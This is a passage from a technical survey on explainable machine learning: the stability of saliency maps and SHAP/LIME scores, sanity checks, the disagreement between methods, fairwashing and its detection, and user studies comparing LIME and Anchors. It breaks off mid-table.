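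The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. With ordinary distance, the limit is about 7L for a table with 12 columns, but about 776L for the 150,000 colour values of a typical input photograph. The guarantee covers only exact Shapley values, so any sampling error is additional.

Averaging over a neighbourhood of the input also guarantees some stability. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients, and C-LIME is a version of LIME that also makes its copies of the input by adding noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how much either method's scores can change as the input changes, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of features. It is proportional to the network's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the width of the noise, so wider noise makes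 the scores more stable.

SmoothGrad makes the scores more stable but less detailed. In the two-input network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives scores of 1.58 and 1.42 at the first input and 1.42 and 1.58 at the second. The ratio falls from 300 to 17, and doubling the standard deviation lowers it to about 8. But x₂ now scores 1.42 at the first input, where small changes to x₂ have no effect. The scores also look much like those of a network that outputs 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, so a reader can't tell whether both inputs matter at once or only the larger one.

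Developers can also make the network itself less sensitive. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that networks that better resist attacks on their predictions have saliency maps that are easier to interpret. However, training a network to resist attacks reduces its accuracy. This training also produces a different network, so it doesn't help explain one already in use.

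### Changing the network's weights

A map that stays the same when the network's weights change completely can't show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training images, then compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

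Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were random, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same, and so did maps from guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network, produced similar-looking pictures.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately, a change that a person looking at the outline could easily miss.

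Later researchers accepted that explanations should depend on the weights but questioned whether this test measures that dependence well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map highlights it, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too.

They designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, each image combines two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depends only on the photograph from a certain group of categories, here the espresso. The trained network classified about 77% of images correctly. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so guided backpropagation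 passes this version of the test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise can pass the test with an excellent score. One common measure of similarity between two maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, which makes this factor very small. Gradients in many networks resemble noise, so part of their success may have nothing to do with the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests something similar, that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier.

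Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should sometimes change little under the test. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no change to the layers after them can make the output depend on it, so its score should be zero before and after the change. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer. When the researchers randomized one layer of such a network, its outputs for 1,000 labels still correlated with the original outputs. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation also did better than the gradient methods.

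Passing the test therefore shows only that a method's output depends on the weights. A failure counts against the method only if randomizing the weights changed what the network responds to.

Recent papers still use the test to support new methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method for finding a set of pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. On 100 ImageNet photographs, masks for trained and fully random networks had an average correlation of 0.278 and an overlap of 0.042. Randomizing every layer avoids the problem of unchanged lower layers. But two random masks that each cover 8% of an image would overlap about as little, so the result doesn't show that the trained network's masks are correct.

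*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) explains how similar a network considers two inputs to be. For a comparison of a bee and a fly, it reports 12 rank correlations between the explanations before and after randomizing different layers. Eleven were between −0.18 and 0.30, but randomizing one particular layer on its own gave 0.92. The explanation may be insensitive to that layer, or the layer may have little effect on the similarity.

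None of these experiments trains the same network twice on the same data with different seeds, so they don't show how much explanations change after ordinary retraining. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, in which case their explanations should differ.

### Swapping one method for another

Data scientists often get conflicting attributions for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often encountered disagreements. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the scores from different methods weren't directly comparable.

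Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. An invented loan decision shows how four of them work.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | income (+) | income (+) |
| **2** | debt (−) | age (+) |
| **3** | age (−) | debt (−) |

Both methods list the same three features, so feature agreement is 3/3. Only income has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Income and debt each have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 2/3. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign, which only income has, so it is 1/3. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, whether or not they are near the top.

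One study compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across different types of data and model. In the same study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary heuristic, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. This is why SHAP and a LIME-like fit give fever opposite signs in Lundberg and Lee's sickness example. One interviewee said that a loan denial could be trusted if bankruptcy counted towards it, but not if another method gave bankruptcy the opposite sign. Before distrusting the denial for that reason, it would be worth checking whether the methods measure the same thing.

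Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, try to resolve disagreements by combining LIME, SHAP and Anchors into one ranking. They weight each method by how simple, faithful and stable its explanation is. They mainly aim for a combined ranking that is never the worst on any of these measures.

Anchors is included in the combined ranking by scoring each condition as 1 minus the share of the data that meets it, so a condition that 10% of people meet scores 0.9. This score measures how restrictive the condition is, which may differ from how much the feature affects the prediction. It also discards the information that the conditions are sufficient together. Combining methods that measure different things can also make the ranking hard to interpret.

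*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that explanation methods agree about it, which again doesn't help with a network already in use. Choosing the most faithful method is also difficult, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that researchers have proposed many ways to measure faithfulness, leaving users unsure how to proceed.

### Stability of rules

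There is less evidence on the stability of rules than on the stability of attributions, and much of what follows is inferred from how the methods work. Whether an existing rule still holds after a small change is a separate question from whether the method would find the same rule again.

Rules have an advantage over feature attributions when the input changes slightly. Mullins (2023), in *The Shape of Explanations*, calls rule-based explanations "perturbation resistant" because each one applies to a whole region around the input. If a credit score of at most 649 is enough for a prediction, the rule still applies when an applicant's score changes from 500 to 510. For an applicant with a score of 648, it stops applying if the score rises by two points. Mullins proves that a classifier has such a rule for every input, apart from negligible edge cases, if nearly every input lies inside a region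 with a single label. The theorem doesn't set a minimum size for these regions, and it covers only rules without exceptions, whereas anchors allow some.

Running Anchors with a new seed may well produce a different rule. Suppose a film review contains "good", "great" and "excellent", and any one of them is enough to keep the rating positive. Three runs could return three different words, because the released code in effect picks at random among short rules that qualify. The three anchors would have no overlap, although all would be correct. A better test than overlap is to check whether the anchor from each run still reaches the required precision on fresh copies.

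**Decision trees** can change completely when the sample changes slightly, because every later test depends on the first one. Suppose the learner starts with the test that best predicts the network's label in the sample. Suppose also that, over all inputs, a test on income is right 80% of the time and a test on debt 79%, with only one of them right on 20% of inputs. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, the debt test scores higher about 24% of the time, so the tree starts with debt instead of income. With 10,000 inputs, this happens only about 1% of the time. Methods like TREPAN can therefore make their trees more stable by using the network to label more inputs. More inputs don't help if two features are interchangeable in the data, because the choice between them is then arbitrary.

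Genetic algorithms add more randomness to the search for rules. Kodavanti and colleagues criticise LIME because small changes in sampling can alter its explanations, and they argue that doctors need lasting rules that are the same for all patients. A finished NeuroRule rule set meets that need, but the genetic search is partly random, so a second run could produce a different rule set for the same network.

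Neuron rules usually lose their meaning when the network is retrained, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping neurons 31 and 45 along with all their connections leaves every prediction unchanged, but a rule about neuron 31 then refers to the wrong neuron. Thresholds are arbitrary too. If a neuron only turns negative totals into zero, doubling its constant and the weights into it, then halving the weights out of it, also leaves every prediction unchanged, but a threshold of 4.32 has to become 8.64. Neither change affects LIME, SHAP or Anchors, which use only the network's outputs.

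Comparing the text of neuron rules from two training runs is therefore pointless, but one can compare the sets of images the rules apply to. Suppose a rule for the digit 2 applies to 180 test images in the first network, and the most similar rule in the second network applies to 200. If 150 images satisfy both rules, then 230 satisfy at least one, and the overlap is 150/230, or 0.65.

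## When scores mislead and when rules mislead

Both scores and rules can lead people to a false conclusion even when they are stable and correctly calculated, usually because people want to know something that the explanation doesn't measure. This can be an honest mistake, but a developer can also cause it on purpose to make an unfair model look fair.

### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva compared Shapley values with abductive explanations in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction, as long as the features in one abductive explanation keep their values. Yet an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and a relevant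 feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a small example with two yes/no features. If feature 1 is true, the model's output is 1. If feature 1 is false, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is true and −0.5 when it is false. For an input with both features true, feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. But if all four combinations of feature values count equally, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 has one of 0.25.

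Calculating the scores for one baseline at a time shows where the zero comes from.

| Baseline (feature 1, feature 2) | Output at baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True, true** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **True, false** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **False, true** | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **False, false** | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

Feature 1 lowers the output compared with one baseline and raises it compared with another, and the two effects cancel out in the average. Looking at the score for each baseline separately would reveal this.

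In a second example, an irrelevant feature has the largest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a decision tree with four yes/no features. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is false and exactly one of the other three is true, and 0 otherwise. When all four are false, the output is 0, and knowing that features 2, 3 and 4 are false is enough to guarantee it. Feature 1 is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.17, while the other three each have −0.12.

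The positive sign has a sensible interpretation. The output can be 1 only if feature 1 is false, so the feature's value is evidence against the actual output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this interpretation because feature 1 plays no part in setting the output to 0 or in changing it. A follow-up report, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), adds that such features are useless for constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the prediction.

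To find out how common these problems are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible yes/no function of four features except the two constant functions. The last column is the number of cases they found divided by the number of inputs.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Cases as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score** | 99.7% | 74.6% |
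| **An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one** | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| **A relevant feature scores zero** | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| **An irrelevant feature has the highest score** | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The percentages of functions are high partly because a function counts if the problem appears for just one of its 16 inputs. The study also gives every possible function equal weight, including many that are more erratic than a trained model is likely to be. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds examples in which the output changes smoothly, so the problem isn't limited to yes/no models. None of these results shows how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

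Much of the dispute is about what "important" means. Shapley values divide up the difference between this output and the average output, which is 0.25 in the first example. They give zero to any feature that never changes the output, but that rule doesn't cover feature 2, which changes the output when feature 1 is false. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva call scores misleading if a score of zero doesn't coincide with irrelevance. These scores meet that definition, but they would mislead only someone who takes zero to mean "cannot affect this prediction". Many people do read it that way, so the criticism matters in practice. A recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), lists misleading scores among the limits of Shapley values.

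### Proposed repairs

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* repairs the scores by keeping the Shapley formula but changing the quantity it divides. The value of a set of features becomes 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the first example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the second, the three relevant features score 1/3 each and feature 1 scores 0. With this change, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

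The new scores lose other information, because they are never negative and don't reflect how much the output would change. They are also still the same for the two husky networks, in which the sets that guarantee the prediction and the sets that can change it swap roles. Létoffé and colleagues prove that counting either kind of set always gives the same Shapley values. The new scores are also hard to calculate, even for some kinds of logical circuit whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to calculate.

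A repair that needs less computation replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, then runs SHAP on that. On six small decision trees that earlier work had used to demonstrate the problem, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, while the modified version never did. But if a model's output is already 0 or 1, this change can only flip the signs of the scores, so feature 1 in the four-feature tree would still have the score with the largest magnitude. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining answers to database queries, suggests a related family of measures as another repair.

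The 2026 paper compares SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that approximates the repaired scores by checking whether features guarantee the prediction within a sample of inputs. It compares the programs' top five features on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two programs have essentially no correlation, which is too strong given the 0.84 on iris flowers.

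The result for digits is also hard to interpret. An image has hundreds of pixels, so a few of them may be enough to rule out every sampled image with a different label. Those pixels would then count as guaranteeing the prediction, even if many images outside the sample are exceptions.

### Would raising a feature raise the output?

A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the feature scores from SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if it treats each feature separately when the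 model adds up separate effects.

When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines that feature's attribution. Suppose the applicant's credit score is 0 on some scale, and the baseline is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attribution is then the output at 0 minus the average of the outputs at −1 and 1. The table gives the outputs of four invented models at five points, and each model is linear between neighboring points.

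| Model | At −1 | At −0.1 | At 0 | At 0.1 | At 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| **B** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| **D** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

A slightly higher credit score helps the applicant in model A, hurts the applicant in model B and makes no difference in model C, but the score gets the same attribution in all three. Model D behaves exactly like model A near the applicant, but the score's attribution has the opposite sign from its attribution in A.

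The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which a model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling, and any procedure that uses only the scores to tell them apart. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here specificity is the probability that the procedure correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly recognises the second, each for the model where that probability is lowest. No procedure can guarantee a sum above 1, and flipping a coin already gives ½ + ½ = 1.

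The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. The second is that the model could combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks can do this, but the theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which can't. It also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice.

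Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a chosen at random, they prove that the sign of the score differs from the direction of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained 20 test inputs for each network. To measure each feature's effect, they made 20 copies of the input, changing only that feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether raising a feature raised the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

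The first of those tests probably makes SHAP look worse than it needs to. The researchers took a high score to mean that raising the feature raises the output. That interpretation is wrong even for a linear model. If such a model favours high incomes, a below-average income gets a negative SHAP score although a higher income would help. They tested this interpretation because published applications use it. The image tests treated every pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a map.

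The theorem shows that being complete and linear doesn't make an attribution method informative about the effect of changing a feature. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, since SHAP is both complete and linear.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In the loan example, this means changing only the credit score and recording the outputs, which takes 20 queries with the number of copies they used. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. They also point to a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result. Removing each criterion and recalculating the result would test that claim.

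*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of single features. It proves that single-feature scores can't represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while group scores can. Group scores address how features act together, but someone who wants to know the effect of a particular change would still have to test it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

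A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Someone who already suspects the tag can check whether an attribution map highlights it. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested the harder case, in which the person reading the map doesn't know what to look for.

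Researchers added artificial cues, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, to medical and ordinary images so that each cue went with one label. They confirmed that the trained networks relied on the cues, then compared these networks' attribution maps with those of networks that didn't. The maps were ineffective at revealing this reliance when the cue was unknown, especially for the blur, which has no outline that a map could highlight. Some maps also suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

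Even a perfect map can highlight a tag only in an image that contains one. If 2% of images have the tag, someone who looks at the maps for 30 random images has about a 55% chance of never seeing it.

Rules have a similar weakness. A rule can mention a tag only if "has a tag" is among the features or concepts the method can use. A neuron rule could depend on the tag without anyone noticing, because its conditions have no names.

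Finding an unknown cue therefore usually requires evidence from outside the explanation. Comparing the network's accuracy on images from different hospitals or cameras may show that something is wrong. Once someone suspects the tag, they can test it directly by pasting it into images with other labels.

### Correlation read as cause

A rule can describe both the data and the model correctly and still suggest a harmful decision. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount a case from the 1990s in which a rule learner found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk. Anyone who took the rule to mean that asthma protects people might have sent home patients who needed urgent care.

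A score for "asthma" would be just as easy to misread. If the model had learned this pattern, the score would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But the rule made the problem easier to spot, because a doctor could see at once that it was medically implausible.

Asthma's effect on the model's prediction is easy to confuse with its effect on the patient. Changing "asthma" from yes to no in the model's input tests only the effect on the prediction. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference data, and show the effect of an intervention only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Learning how asthma affects patients requires an experiment or knowledge of how the data came about, such as who received intensive care.

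### Conditions that don't match their names

For an image, a condition such as "pollen on the hind legs" normally means that a detector's score was high enough, but people usually take a condition's name at face value.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 bee photographs show pollen on the hind legs, and the detector responds to 90% of these and 30% of the other 800. It then responds to 180 photographs with pollen and 240 without, so only 43% of the photographs that satisfy the condition "pollen" actually show pollen. A rule with this condition might still predict the network's output with very high precision, because a rule's precision doesn't depend on whether its conditions are named correctly.

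Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, try to reduce this problem. Their method, FLUENT, explains an image by choosing from a list of rules written by experts. According to one rule, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. FLUENT chooses the rule that best fits the network's label and the outputs of the concept detectors, after allowing for how often each is wrong.

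It also uses pictures to explain the conditions to people who don't know the terms. For a concept that should be present, it highlights the patch of the photograph that, when covered, lowers the detector's score most. For a concept that should be absent, it shows a similar photograph that contains it. These pictures show what the detector responds to, but if the detector mistakes a yellow leg for pollen, the highlight will be on the leg. A better check is to show people a random sample of images that satisfy the condition and ask how many contain pollen.

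FLUENT's rules can also mislead because, as Mirhaji and colleagues state, the chosen rule doesn't reconstruct how the network made its decision. If the network recognised a bee by the flower it was sitting on, FLUENT could still display the rule about green colouring and pollen. The confidence attached to a rule is only its share of the total score for the listed rules, and these shares add up to 100% even if none of the rules fits the image well.

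### A group hidden in an average

A rule can have high precision overall and still be useless for a small group. Suppose a rule applies to 1,000 inputs and is right on 98% of them, but all 20 errors fall in a group of 40. The rule is then wrong on half of that group.

| Inputs satisfying the rule | Number | Rule is right | Rule is wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The group** | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
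| **Everyone else** | 960 | 960 | 0 | 100% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 98% |

The rule is perfect for everyone outside the group but no better than a coin flip for people in it, at least if there are only two possible predictions. The overall figure of 98% doesn't describe either set of people well.

Spot checks can easily miss the problem. Someone who examines 50 of the 1,000 inputs at random will see about two members of the group and has about a 35% chance of seeing no errors. Calculating precision separately for each group reveals the problem. With 20 errors in 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the group's precision runs from about 35% to 65%, far below the overall 98%.

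Checking many small groups also produces false alarms. If a rule is wrong on 2% of inputs in every group, about 0.8% of groups of 40 inputs will have four or more errors by chance. Someone who checks 100 such groups should therefore expect the rule's precision to be 90% or less in roughly one of them, and should test the rule on new inputs from that group before drawing conclusions.

If nobody recorded who belongs to the group, one can look for what the 20 errors have in common. Adding a condition that excludes the group then gives a rule with 100% precision on the remaining 960 inputs. But this leaves the 40 people in the group without an explanation, and it may be hard to find one for them with the same method.

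Averages of SHAP scores can hide a group too, and plotting the scores for separate groups is the corresponding check.

### A model that recognises the test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, show how a developer can hide a biased model from both methods. The attack works because altered copies often look different from real inputs. The developer trains a detector to tell them apart and combines it with two models:

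e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) if it doesn't

Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Real applicants get biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly query the harmless model.

A simplified loan example shows the effect on Shapley values. The biased model rejects all women. The harmless model ignores gender and rejects everyone with code 1 in a meaningless column. The applicant is a woman with code 1, and the baseline is a man with code 0. The detector recognises both mixtures, a woman with code 0 and a man with code 1, as artificial.

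| Input | What the detector decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman, code 1 (the applicant)** | real | reject |
| **Woman, code 0** | artificial | accept |
| **Man, code 1** | artificial | reject |
| **Man, code 0 (the baseline)** | real | accept |

The Shapley values for rejection are 0 for gender and 1 for the code. Without the attack, they would be 1 for gender and 0 for the code, although the attack changes neither real person's decision.

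The attack doesn't always work on SHAP. If the woman has code 0 and the man has code 1, the Shapley values are again 1 for gender and 0 for the code. The scores have to add up to the difference between the two real decisions, and the code can't account for that difference because the harmless model would have accepted her.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on data about criminal justice, crime rates and credit, using models that depended entirely on a sensitive feature such as race or gender. The attack could make LIME rank a harmless feature first and hide the sensitive one. It was less effective against SHAP, particularly when the harmless model used two features instead of one.

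Rules can fail in the same way if the method that finds them uses altered copies. In the example above, Anchors would return {code 1}, because every copy with code 1 leads to rejection. Even the simple test of changing only the gender in a woman's record and querying the model again could fail, because the detector may classify the altered record as artificial.

One defence is to make the copies more realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) found in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* that LIME and SHAP were more robust to the attack when they used generators that had learned what the training data look like. The protection depends on the generator, since a developer could train the detector to recognise the generator's flaws. Another defence is to compare decisions on real applications from similar men and women, which requires no altered copies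 and in this example would reveal the bias at once.

### Rules that leave out a forbidden feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How Do I Fool You?*, show that a rule set can agree closely with a biased model without mentioning the features that make it biased. For a bail-decision model that used race and gender, they built explanations that relied instead on features correlated with them. Study participants familiar with the law were far more willing to trust the model after seeing such an explanation than after seeing one that mentioned race and gender.

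An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose that a model predicts "high risk" for everyone in group A and for nobody in group B. Each group has 500 people, and 475 people in group A but only 25 in group B live in certain postcodes. The rule "if a person lives in one of these postcodes, the model predicts high risk" has a precision and a recall of 95%, and as a predictor it agrees with the model on 95% of people. The rule describes the predictions accurately, but anyone who concludes from it that the model ignores group membership is wrong.

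The remaining 5% are 50 people whose postcode is typical of the other group, and the rule disagrees with the model on all of them. One should therefore test agreement separately on people for whom the forbidden feature and its likely substitutes would lead to different predictions. Changing only the forbidden feature is also a good test if the model hasn't been set up to recognise artificial inputs.

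A developer could also deliberately mislead with scores, by choosing a coding and a baseline that give a man's gender a score of zero. Recalculating the scores with several baselines would expose this.

### Fairwashing and how to detect it

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) automated the search for rules that make a model look fairer than it is. Their method, LaundryML, looks for short rule lists that agree with an unfair model but treat groups more equally. It measures unfairness as the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. It can produce a list that describes the whole model or one that justifies a decision about a single person. On data about income and reoffending, it found rule lists that agreed with the models on most cases but were considerably fairer.

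Fairwashing is easiest when the disadvantaged group is small. Suppose a bank's model approves 540 of 900 applicants from the majority (60%) and 40 of 100 from a minority (40%). A rule list that approves 20 more minority applicants, but otherwise agrees with the model, approves 60% of each group. The list looks like an excellent explanation because it agrees with the model on 98% of all applicants, but it agrees on only 80% of minority applicants.

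When the two groups are equal in size, the list has to disagree with the model more often to remove the same gap. If the model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, the list has to change at least 100 decisions to give both groups the same approval rate, so it can agree with the model on at most 90% of applicants. If the list must agree with the model on 95% of applicants, it can still halve the gap from 20 percentage points to 10.

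In *Characterizing the Risk of Fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring this risk by finding the range of unfairness among all explanations that agree closely enough with the model. A wide range gives the developer a lot of freedom to choose a flattering explanation. They also found that a fairwashed explanation can work for people who weren't in the data used to build it, and even for other models. An explanation that passes a test on new applicants may therefore still be fairwashed.

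*Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces a detection method called FRAUD-Detect. It counts the four possible combinations of the model's decision and the explanation's decision in each group, then measures how much the groups differ. Comparing only the rates of agreement would miss some cases. In the example with equal groups, a fairwashed list could turn 50 men's approvals into rejections and 50 women's rejections into approvals. Agreement would be 90% in both groups, even though the disagreements would go in opposite directions.

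Shamsabadi and colleagues found much larger differences for deliberately fairwashed explanations than for honest ones. They also report that the method still works when the developer knows about it and tries to evade it. But honest simplification can also produce some differences, so a large difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent.

An auditor with these counts can also calculate the model's own approval rate for each group. In the bank example, the rates of 60% and 40% are direct evidence of a gap, whatever the rule list suggests. Comparing the model with the explanation still helps show whether the bank has described its model honestly.

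### Failures and checks

| Failure | Style | How it shows | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one** | Scores | A feature that guarantees the prediction scores near zero | Calculate scores for separate baselines; test which features guarantee the prediction |
| **A score read as the effect of a change** | Scores | The score is positive, but raising the feature lowers the output | Change the feature and query the model |
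| **An unsuspected cue** | Both | Explanations look sensible, but accuracy drops on images from elsewhere | Compare accuracy across sources; add or remove the suspected cue |
| **Correlation read as cause** | Both | A harmful condition seems to protect people | Find out how the data came about; run an experiment |
| **A misleading name** | Rules and concept scores | Images that satisfy a condition don't show what its name suggests | Have people label a random sample of those images |
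| **A hidden group** | Both | Errors cluster in a small part of the data | Calculate precision, or plot scores, for each group |
| **A prediction near the boundary** | Rules | The anchor is very long | Look at the predicted probability |
| **A pattern found only in training data** | Rules | Precision falls on new inputs | Test on inputs that played no part in finding the rule |
| **A moving saliency map** | Scores | Nearly identical images get different maps | Repeat the explanation with small changes to the image |
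| **A model that recognises altered copies** | Both | A meaningless feature seems to explain everything | Compare decisions on similar real inputs; use realistic copies |
| **A forbidden feature left out** | Both | A correlated feature takes its place, or the choice of baseline sets its score to zero | Test cases where the two features point in different directions; try several baselines |
| **Fairwashing** | Rules | The explanation is fairer than the model | Compare the disagreements by group; measure the model's own decision rates |

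## Whether people predict the network better with scores or with rules

People predict the network better with rules in some experiments and with scores in others, and many of the differences are small or uncertain. The result depends on the data, whether people can see the explanation while they answer, and whether they may decline to answer.

In the usual test, called forward simulation, people see some of the network's predictions with explanations, then predict its output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, which is usually harder, people either predict the output for an edited input or make an edit themselves that changes the output. In both tests the right answer is whatever the network predicts, even if the network is wrong.

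Some researchers also let people answer "I don't know". A person's precision is then the share of their predictions that match the network, and it can be high just because they answer only the easiest cases. Suppose a cautious person answers 10 of 100 cases and gets them all right, while a bolder one answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The cautious person has the higher precision, 100% compared with 80%, but predicts the network correctly on 70 fewer cases. Precision therefore means little without the share of cases answered, just as a rule's precision means little without its coverage.

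### When people may decline to answer

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME and Anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted the outputs of models that predicted income and re-arrest, and a system's answers to questions about two images. The researchers told them to make a prediction only when very confident.

For each table, the students saw ten predictions without explanations and then predicted ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one table and Anchors for the other. For the images, they predicted the answers to 20 questions before and after seeing the explanations, again switching methods between images. LIME showed at most five features, and each anchor had one to five conditions.

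| Task (explanations seen) | Precision: LIME | Precision: Anchors | Cases answered: LIME | Cases answered: Anchors | Seconds: LIME | Seconds: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income (one)** | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| **Income (two)** | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| **Re-arrest (one)** | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
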